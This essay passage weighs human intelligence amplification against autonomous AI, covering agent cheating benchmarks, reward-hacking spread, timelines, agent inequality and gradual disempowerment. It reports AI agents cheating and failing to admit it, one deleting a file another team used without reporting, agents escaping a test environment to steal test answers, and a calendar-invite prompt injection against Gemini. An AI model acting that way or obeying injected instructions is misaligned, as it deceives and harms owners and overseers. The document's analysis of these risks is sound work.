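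In 2010 he added that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded". Laws and contracts work partly because no individual can overpower everyone else. Someone who became a thousand times more capable over a weekend could ignore them, and would still hold their old grudges. If many people improved over decades, the rest of society would have time to adapt.

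The philosopher David Pearce argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that the greatest threat to the future of conscious life is unchanged human nature, not a rogue AI. He points out that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. He wants people to rewrite their own genes to become kinder and happier as well as more intelligent.

This history is a good reason not to trust amplified people with unlimited power, but it doesn't show that AI would treat us better. A mind built from scratch would have neither evolved hatred nor evolved affection. Today's AI systems aren't built from scratch in the sense Vinge had in mind, because companies train them on human writing, which contains plenty of fraud and revenge as well as kindness. This training teaches them a great deal about human values but doesn't guarantee that they will act on those values.

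Vinge also doubted that a person would keep the same values as their mind became much greater. He asked what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with "the soul that it was originally". Starting with human values is an advantage, but those values may not last through a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, takes this concern further. Uploaded people would never age and could share memories directly, so Torres thinks we would classify them as a new species, and that a merge could therefore be one way humanity disappears. Torres contrasts Altman's old essay with his statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". This is a strong objection to uploading but a weak one to an agent in a pair of glasses.

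### Is it harder to change a brain than to build an AI?

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compared AI with modifying the brain itself. He argued that the brain did not evolve to be upgraded. Its parts work together within narrow limits, and even a neurotransmitter imbalance can cause serious mental illness. The further an enhanced brain moves from its natural design, the greater the risk of insanity.

One improvement can cause a new problem, as in an experiment Pearce describes. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seemed to feel more pain. Pearce suggests that a person who made the same change could make a second one to reduce the pain. He admits that the number of factors to consider would quickly grow.

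A mistake could also endanger other people. Yudkowsky asked how much damage an evil augmented person could do, and whether one might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. In contrast, he thought engineers could in principle design an AI to remain stable as it improved itself.

He also expected AI to arrive first. He compared amplifying human intelligence to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, in stages, without killing it or making it very uncomfortable. Anyone who could do this would have to understand flight well enough to build the aircraft, which would be easier. His prediction has held up well. AI can now settle famous mathematical problems, while memory implants are still in small trials with patients.

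His argument does not apply to tools outside the head, such as glasses, because using them doesn't carry the risk of madness that comes with rewiring neurons. But if the brain stays the same, most of the growth in ability has to come from the machine.

### The person inherits the machine's faults

In *Intelligence Augmentation*, Tyler expects the machine part to take over the brain's functions one domain at a time, until people can discard the brain. He therefore considers augmentation mostly a route to machine intelligence rather than an alternative to it. People may well choose to keep their brains even if their brains become useless for work. But once a machine makes most of the decisions, its aims affect what the pair does more than its owner's aims do.

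In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often current AI agents cheat, meaning that they get credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose or crosses a boundary. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

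The table below also uses figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If a model cheats on a task with probability p, the chance that it cheats at least once in 20 tasks is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. This assumes that every task is as likely to lead to cheating as Gray Swan's and that cheating on one task does not affect the chance of cheating on another, so the last column is only a rough guide to everyday use.

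| Model | Runs in which it cheated | At least one cheat in 20 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99% |

In one of the scenarios, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Our scientist's agent might similarly leave out a few volunteers whose results didn't fit, and she would publish the finding under her own name. Her good intentions would not prevent the fraud, because she would not know about it.

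These were low-stakes tasks, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the concern that such cheating signals worse problems when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. It also mentions a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

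*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents, 622 of them involving destructive actions. Nobody has verified these reports, and they don't measure how often agents behave well, but they suggest that agents also misbehave outside laboratories.

An owner can't rely on asking her agent whether it cheated. In tests reported in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked models this question. They did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The tests differed from Gray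 Swan's, so these rates don't show how much newer models have improved.

Checking a sample of the agent's work would help only a little. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions and cheats in 4.1 per cent of them, it cheats about 41 times. An owner who reviews ten decisions at random has only a 34 per cent chance of picking at least one of those 41, and she still has to recognise the cheating.

Agents can also learn to cheat from other people's agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with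 no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none.

This weakens one of Buterin's safeguards. An independent model might stop a particular cheat, but the other agents might still copy it. Personal agents may see less of one another's work than Vaid's did, especially if their owners value privacy. But if the agents cooperate closely, a careful owner's agent could pick up faults that began in a stranger's.

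The best agents cheat rarely, which makes both amplification and autonomous AI safer. Supporters of amplification can fairly add that a person will catch some of the remaining cheats. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, and there is no comparable evidence that an owner's supervision makes nearly as much difference as the choice of model. An amplified person can refuse to let her agent take a dangerous step, but she won't see most of the steps, so she still needs its makers to solve alignment.

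### Would amplified researchers solve alignment sooner?

Amplification could also improve safety indirectly, by helping researchers work out how to align AI. Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous researcher called Janus proposed this in their February 2023 essay *Cyborgism*. At the time, OpenAI planned to hand more and more alignment research to AI assistants while people supervised. Kees and Janus instead wanted researchers to do the thinking themselves, using language models that had no goals of their own.

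One of their tools, Loom, shows many possible continuations of a text, generated by a language model. The researcher picks one, edits it and asks for more, so the text grows like a tree and she can return to any branch. If she chooses among eight continuations at a time, each choice is a selection of three bits in Ashby's terms, and 40 choices add up to 120 bits. The model writes most of the words, but she can steer the text far from what the model would have written alone.

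The proposal fits today's models less well, because companies now train most of them to pursue tasks as agents. Kees and Janus themselves discussed a more lasting objection, that such tools could also help people build more powerful AI. A researcher who gets better at explaining how a model works may also learn how to make it more capable.

Tools that speed up all research equally don't change whether dangerous AI or reliable alignment comes first. Suppose that at today's pace, dangerous AI is four years away and reliable alignment is eight. If the tools double the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in two years and alignment in four. Alignment is still late, and governments have two fewer years to respond. For alignment to come first in this example, the tools have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as they speed up AI research.

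Agents may help AI research more than safety research. Researchers can measure whether a model has become faster or better at programming, so agents can try many changes and keep those that work. Researchers have a much harder time measuring whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested, and an agent that cheats on a safety test could make an unsafe model look safe. But much safety research is ordinary programming, and some of it needs less computing power than training a new model. A company could also assign most of its agents to safety research.

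Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar took up the idea later in February 2023 in their essay *Cyborg Periods*. They expected many fields to go through a period, as chess did, when people and AI together outdo either alone. These periods would start and end at different times in different fields. If people stay useful in alignment research longer than in the rest of AI research, an AI company may end up waiting for its safety researchers, and it would need a strong reason not to go ahead without them.

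### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

Yudkowsky now wants people to become more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They call for an international halt, and suggest using biotechnology to produce people clever enough to solve alignment, or at least to recognise when a plan for it won't work.

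This seems to reverse his 2008 comparison, but he was then thinking of an AI that engineers would deliberately design to stay stable. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that companies now grow AI systems through training and don't understand what goes on inside them. If nobody can design an AI to be safe, AI loses its main advantage over an enhanced brain.

In 2024 the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen surveyed methods that might produce large numbers of exceptionally intelligent people. The methods included editing genes in adult brains, connecting brains to machines or to one another, transplanting brain tissue and simulating brains on computers. He thought choosing or changing genes before birth was the most likely to work.

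A simplified calculation shows why this might have a large effect. If 10,000 places in the genome affected intelligence equally, and each had an even chance of holding the favourable variant, the average person would have 5,000 favourable variants, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. Someone with 5,250 would be five standard deviations above average, which happens by chance in about one in 3.5 million people. Raising an average genome to that level would take changes at only 250 places, or 2.5 per cent of the total.

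The calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the normal range, and the mice that felt more pain suggest that side effects may add up too. Present methods are also far less powerful. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points. Better genetic predictors can increase the gain, but choosing among a couple's embryos can't produce variants that neither parent has.

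In 2008 Yudkowsky said that enhancement has little value for safety unless it creates minds beyond the human range, since one could instead recruit a very intelligent person who already exists. That is too strict, because there are few such people, and ten thousand of them working on alignment would be a great improvement even if none was smarter than Einstein. But they might disagree with Yudkowsky about what to do, and some might decide to build superintelligence sooner.

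### The timing problem

Enhanced children have to grow up before they can do research. Even with a perfect method, which does not exist, a child conceived today would turn 25 in about 2052. Pearce writes that proper trials of radical genetic enhancement would take decades, because people live so long, and that gains passed down through generations would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He expects adults who edit their own genes to make much faster progress, starting later this century. AI could speed up the laboratory work, but children would still need years to grow up.

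AI may be much closer. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

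Less than three months earlier, even the group member who expected the fastest progress gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group changed its mind mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. From that report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of an effect that large by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent.

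A forecast that changed this much in three months could easily change again, but the group would have to be wrong by decades for genetically enhanced people to grow up before superhuman AI researchers arrive. If the AI researchers arrived in 2037, ten years later than forecast, the first enhanced children would still be in primary school.

Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align such a system. They want the industry to pause or substantially slow its work, ideally with a pause followed by an international agreement. A pause of a year or two, like Buterin's proposed cut in computing power, would give people time to respond to a crisis or improve safety tests, but not to raise a new generation of researchers. That would require a halt of at least 25 years, plus the time needed to develop a safe method.

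A long halt has to become stricter over time, because researchers keep finding ways to build the same AI with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, it would be about 33 million times smaller after 25 years, and limiting large data centres would no longer be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods. They would require international monitoring of anyone with more computing power than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

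*Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that limiting AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It predicts that humanity will accept the risk for now, and will need to merge with machines to keep control of the world. But implants face the same timing problem, since healthy people still can't get them. Musk told Urban in 2017 that he didn't want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of the brain interfaces people would use to merge with it. Only external agents could amplify large numbers of people by 2027, and they are the tools whose safety depends most directly on AI companies.

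### The facts in dispute

Most people who hold these positions want humans to survive and keep some say over their future. They disagree about several questions that evidence could help settle.

One open question is whether an owner's judgement makes a capable agent safer. Researchers could plant harmful steps in agents' plans and compare an agent working alone, one reviewed by its owner, and one reviewed by a second AI. They would need to record how many harmful steps got through in each case and how long the review took. If owners caught most of the harmful steps without much delay, Buterin's proposal would look much stronger. If they mainly approved what the agent gave them, amplification would offer little protection beyond the agent's own alignment.

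Another question is whether cheating will stay rare as agents take on longer and more important work. A model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of short tests may cheat more or less often when it runs a laboratory for a month. The case for stopping AI until people are more intelligent becomes weaker if developers can keep cheating rare in such work. But if cheating gets worse as models become more capable, merging with them becomes more dangerous too.

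It is much harder to find out whether people would stay sane and kind as they became far more intelligent. Today's brilliant people are a poor guide because their intelligence is within the range that evolution produced. Studying enhanced people could provide better evidence, but it would take decades, and Vinge's fear of sudden amplification is a good reason not to rush.

The plan to enhance people first also depends on whether governments can enforce a halt for 25 years or more. Governments have kept some dangerous technologies rare for that long. Nuclear weapons, for example, have spread to far fewer countries than many people feared in the 1960s. But AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, because it becomes twice as easy to build every year and is useful for everyday work such as writing software.

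## Who gains power when amplification comes through personal agents?

Even an agent that never cheats could give its owner a great deal of power over people with worse agents. When Vinge wrote about amplification in 1993, he reported an informal reviewer's objection that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", but he did not answer it. Rich people can already hire better lawyers, but a lawyer works perhaps 2,000 hours a year and may refuse a cruel or pointless case. An amplified person could put a thousand agents on a single dispute and keep them there for years.

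### The case for giving everyone an agent

Mark Zuckerberg wants to amplify everyone. In a July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he described an agent that knows its owner deeply and helps her reach her own goals. Others in the industry, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He repeated the argument in a September 2026 speech, saying the safe path is to "distribute this technology widely and create the right checks and balances" (AsiaOne, *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*, 2026). He has also kept Meta out of his rivals' calls for a coordinated slowdown.

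The argument for distributing agents widely is better than its source might suggest. People want different things and know more about their own lives than any planner does, so a billion people directing their own agents would probably find good uses that no company would think of. Wide distribution also limits what any one owner can do. A landlord with a superhuman negotiator is much less of a threat to tenants who have one too. If the strongest systems stay with a few companies or governments, those organisations become the elite that Vinge's reviewer feared.

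But the argument works only if the agents are roughly equal and act in their owners' interests. Zuckerberg also promised less in the letter than he seemed to, because he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". If three billion people rent their agents from one company, that company still controls the superintelligence they all use.

### Would the agents be equal?

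The people who build AI already use far more of it than most people could afford. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using over $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, according to OpenAI's November report, roughly ten times what a typical full-time American worker earns in a day. The figure uses list prices, so it overstates what the company pays, and the researchers use the AI for work, not in their private lives. It still suggests how much AI a skilled person can use when someone else pays.

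Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance on difficult tests drops by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continues, $2,400 worth of today's AI will cost between $240 and $480 in a year, and between about $2 and $19 in three years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the performance of the best models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

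Whether this solves the problem depends on what the agent is for. A patient who wants to understand a scan report gains just as much from a good agent even if a billionaire has a better one, but a tenant bargaining with a landlord gains less if the landlord's agent is stronger. In such contests, being a year behind may matter as much in 2030 as it does now. AI companies also have unreleased models, such as the one that settled the invariant subspace problem, so their staff are further ahead than one would guess from public prices.

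In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways people's agents can be unequal: whether a person can get and use one, how good it is, and how many she can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier technology because owners can delegate to many of them at once and the agents compete directly with one another. Extra agents tend to improve results on hard tasks, but if they are all alike, their work increasingly overlaps. Someone who spends a hundred times as much therefore probably gets much less than a hundred times the advantage.

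Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how an agent's quality affects trade in real goods. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without asking for approval. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent's users lost around an eighth of the price. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model, since people who gave that instruction did no better once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

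The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Because the participants were colleagues trading items like ping-pong balls and old snowboards in a friendly market, the experiment provides little evidence about how large the losses would be against a determined company. But it is good evidence that customers can't be relied on to detect a bad agent and switch to a better one.

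One remedy is to guarantee everyone an adequate agent, as many countries guarantee schooling. Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal for "universal basic agency", which would entitle all citizens to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones. That would do a lot for people who struggle with forms or can't afford legal advice, but less for the tenant, whose landlord could still have a better agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another suggestion, that agents carry credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. A landlord who profits from having the better agent would have no reason to agree to this unless the law required it.

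### Whom does the agent serve?

Steve Mann, the wearable-computer pioneer who blocked out advertisements, thought the wearer had to control the device. Sandberg describes Mann's demand that computers respond to their users instead of making people adapt to someone else's built-in assumptions. Mann wanted the wearable to turn the body into "a sovereign space". It would always be ready, help while its wearer did other things, and stand between her and the world, filtering what reached her and controlling what information about her got out.

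Mann built his own equipment, so he could control whose interests it served. Few owners of a modern agent have that control. After losing access to Wikipedia in Beijing, Sandberg concluded that others can censor, manipulate, delete or commercialise parts of a person's exoself, and that a court can subpoena those parts. Something similar has already happened to chatbot users. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that its customers had deleted. The customers had no part in the dispute, and the order stayed in force for months.

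A company can also influence an agent in ways that are much harder to spot. Suppose our scientist asks her agent for a hotel near a conference. The agent narrows 1,000 hotels to four, and she picks one. If the company earns a commission from some of the hotels, it can make the agent favor them in the shortlist without overruling her. She might pay $10 more than she needed to and still be happy, like the people whom Haiku represented.

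Meta has an obvious reason to do this, since it earns nearly all its money from advertising. The commentator Nick Heer is openly hostile to the company, but *‘Mark’* (Heer, 2026) quotes a profile of Zuckerberg in which competitors and investors expect him to use AI to increase revenue "by improving ads". Meta would therefore have to give up money to keep the agent acting entirely in its owner's interest, though this doesn't prove that Muse favours advertisers.

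Some legal scholars want the law to require loyalty. In 2016 Jack Balkin of Yale proposed treating companies that hold sensitive information about people as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later developed a duty of loyalty for companies that people trust with their data. Such a duty would forbid an agent's maker from using what it knows about the owner against her interests. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that company directors already owe a duty to shareholders, and that a business built on targeted advertising can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when doing so costs shareholders money, which seems right. Enforcing the duty would be harder, because no owner can prove that her own agent was biased. However, a regulator could send the same 10,000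 requests to an agent with and without commissions at stake and compare the results.

With a hosted agent, the model and usually the records sit on a company's computers. The owner could instead download a model whose internal settings, or weights, are public and run the agent on her own machine. Nobody could then change the model overnight or hand over her records without her knowledge. Sharp and colleagues point out that she would instead depend on good hardware and the skill to maintain it. She would also still have to trust whoever trained the model.

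Sam Altman argues that local models are an inefficient use of scarce memory chips. In an interview quoted in *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (Tangermann, 2026), he called it "quite terrible" to have so many of them in people's own computers. He has a point, because a machine that its owner uses for an hour a day is idle 96 per cent of the time, while a data centre can share the same chips among many customers. But people accept idle capacity in other things they own, such as kitchens, and his company, OpenAI, sells the hosted alternative. A reasonable compromise might be to keep records and private matters on a local model and send only the hardest questions to a hosted one, with the personal details removed.

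### Can strangers turn an agent against its owner?

A stranger can also influence someone's agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email, perhaps in white letters on a white page. The agent's language model receives the owner's request and the contents of the page or email as one stream of text, and it has no completely reliable way to distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read. The agent may therefore follow the hidden instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

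In January 2026 researchers at the security company Miggo described a demonstration attack on Google's assistant, Gemini. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's schedule, Gemini read the invitation, wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar entry that the attacker could see in many workplace set-ups, and gave the victim a harmless answer. The victim did not have to click on anything or accept the invitation. Google fixed the flaw.

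The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an agent is most vulnerable when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. A personal agent needs all three abilities to be much use, because it has to check its owner's plans, read her mail and write to people for her. Developers can reduce the danger by giving strangers' messages to a separate model that has no access to private records. They can also, as Buterin proposed, make the agent ask its owner before it does anything risky, though this helps only if she reads what she approves.

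Attackers also benefit from scale. If ten million people use the same agent and an attack succeeds one time in a thousand, sending one message to all of them compromises 10,000 agents. A con artist who had to talk to each victim could not reach that many people. Giving everyone the same powerful agent spreads ability widely, but it also gives anyone who finds a flaw in it some power over all its users.

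### People who never agreed to be recorded

A perfectly loyal and secure agent can still harm people other than its owner. Mann hoped wearable cameras would let individuals watch the institutions that watch them, a practice he called sousveillance. Sandberg notes that Mann had run-ins with people who objected to being recorded. Because only Mann had a recording, his account of each quarrel carried more weight.

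Meta's glasses have drawn the same complaints because some wearers have recorded people without permission. AsiaOne reported that the company was due to start selling a model with no camera in October 2026. According to Heer, Zuckerberg avoided the question when an interviewer asked whether privacy worries had prompted the camera-free model. Meta has also reportedly been testing its always-on glasses. TechRadar's *Meta’s super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* reported in July that executives had apparently not yet decided what rules the AI should follow.

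Refusing to buy such glasses gives a person little protection. If 5 per cent of people wore them all day, someone who passed 100 randomly chosen people would have a 99.4 per cent chance of passing at least one wearer (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A recording can also reveal much more than it once could. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a face-search service and public databases, which let them find the names and home addresses of strangers they passed.

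Laws on recording are mostly designed for cases where somebody decides to record a particular conversation. Some American states require everyone in a private conversation to consent, while others require consent from only one participant, who can be the wearer. Neither rule suits a device that records continuously. The glasses could delete strangers' faces and keep only written notes, but then they couldn't remind a wearer of the name of someone she had met, which is one of the main reasons to want them. And if the pictures go to the company's servers, the wearer is gathering images for an institution, whereas Mann intended wearers to watch institutions.

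### Could everyone gain from an agent and still lose influence?

Suppose engineers solved all these problems, and everyone had an equally good agent that was loyal, secure and discreet. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still lose control of their future, even if no AI rebelled and no small group seized power.

Kulveit and colleagues first ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But they think it matters more that these systems need people. A customer has money to buy coffee mainly because her work is useful to someone. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. States have built schools and extended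 political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers.

If machines do the work better, this need disappears. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, for the same reasons that a slow human reviewer holds back a fast laboratory. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. These changes reinforce one another, since companies can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Vinge wrote in 1993 that governments might decide "they no longer need citizens", an idea he credited to the engineer Eric Drexler.

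This might not feel like a loss at first. Suppose the economy becomes 20 times larger while labour's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 6 per cent. Total wages double, so workers can buy twice as much, and each has an excellent agent as well. But through their wages, workers now direct only a tenth as large a share of the economy as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call the worse version absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. In their simple model of the danger, wages rise for years and then collapse before automation is complete, so early prosperity would be weak evidence that workers were safe.

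Personal agents could speed this up. An owner who lets her agent choose her groceries, summarise the news and recommend a candidate saves time, and each choice may be a good one by her own standards. But people deliberately influence the economy and the government through what they buy and how they vote. If she stops thinking about these choices, she is less likely to notice when either one stops serving her.

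### Replies to the argument

Defenders of personal agents can say that loyal agents would give ordinary people more influence than they have ever had. People lose to large organisations partly because they have no time to read contracts or find others with the same complaint. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. The agents of a million tenants could compare leases and organise a rent strike within a day. Agents could also warn their owners if people were losing influence.

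Kulveit and colleagues hold that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. The reason is competition. A loyal adviser to one fishing crew will tell it to keep fishing while the stock declines, because the other crews will catch whatever it leaves. Similarly, a loyal agent may tell a company's owner to replace her staff with AI, since she will go bankrupt if she alone refuses. To prevent this, agents would have to help people make and enforce agreements that bind everyone. They might be very good at this, but nobody has shown it at close to the scale required.

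Another reply is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. If people owned shares in AI companies and kept the vote, everyone could live as pensioners do. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Countries that live on oil may be a closer comparison, since their governments can also fund themselves without taxing labour much. Many of them are dictatorships, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a state no longer depends on its citizens' work, at least if they are already strong. That is also a reason to settle who owns the machines while workers can still bargain.

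The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is fair, and a long halt or a technical barrier would leave many jobs to people. But given the pace of AI progress over the past year, counting on either would be unwise.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

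Researchers can look for early signs of disempowerment in individual lives, although no single study can test an argument about whole societies over decades. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and others worked at Anthropic.

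They counted a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs were false, her value judgements were not really her own, or her actions went against her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

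A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked separately for signs of actual disempowerment, such as expressions of regret.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | About one in |
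|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300 |

In the worst conversations, Claude told people that they really were prophets or victims of organised surveillance. Other people asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

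The exact rates are uncertain. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Errors matter more when counting something rare. A rate of 0.076 per cent means about 1,140 conversations, and if the model had wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe, about 300 of them would be mistakes. On the other hand, many people who come to regret taking an AI's advice never tell it, so their regret goes uncounted.

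These rates are low, and most people who use Claude for work face little risk. But the rates are per conversation, and a personal agent would talk to its owner every day. Someone who has five conversations a day would have 1,825 in a year and, if severe cases occurred at random, a 75 per cent chance of at least one. Severe cases probably cluster among people who are already in trouble, which makes them rarer for everyone else and more dangerous for those people.

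Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to the larger argument through human-AI teams. People will probably have to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with independent machines. If those teams win because they are faster, but their writing and decisions no longer reflect the values of their human members, human values will lose influence even though a person still signs everything. The study doesn't show that this is happening at work, where the rates were lowest.

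In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings could explain the rise. The paper's most worrying result is that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such ratings to train their models, and customers may choose between agents by the same preferences. An agent that agrees with its owner could therefore outsell one that helps her find out whether she is right.
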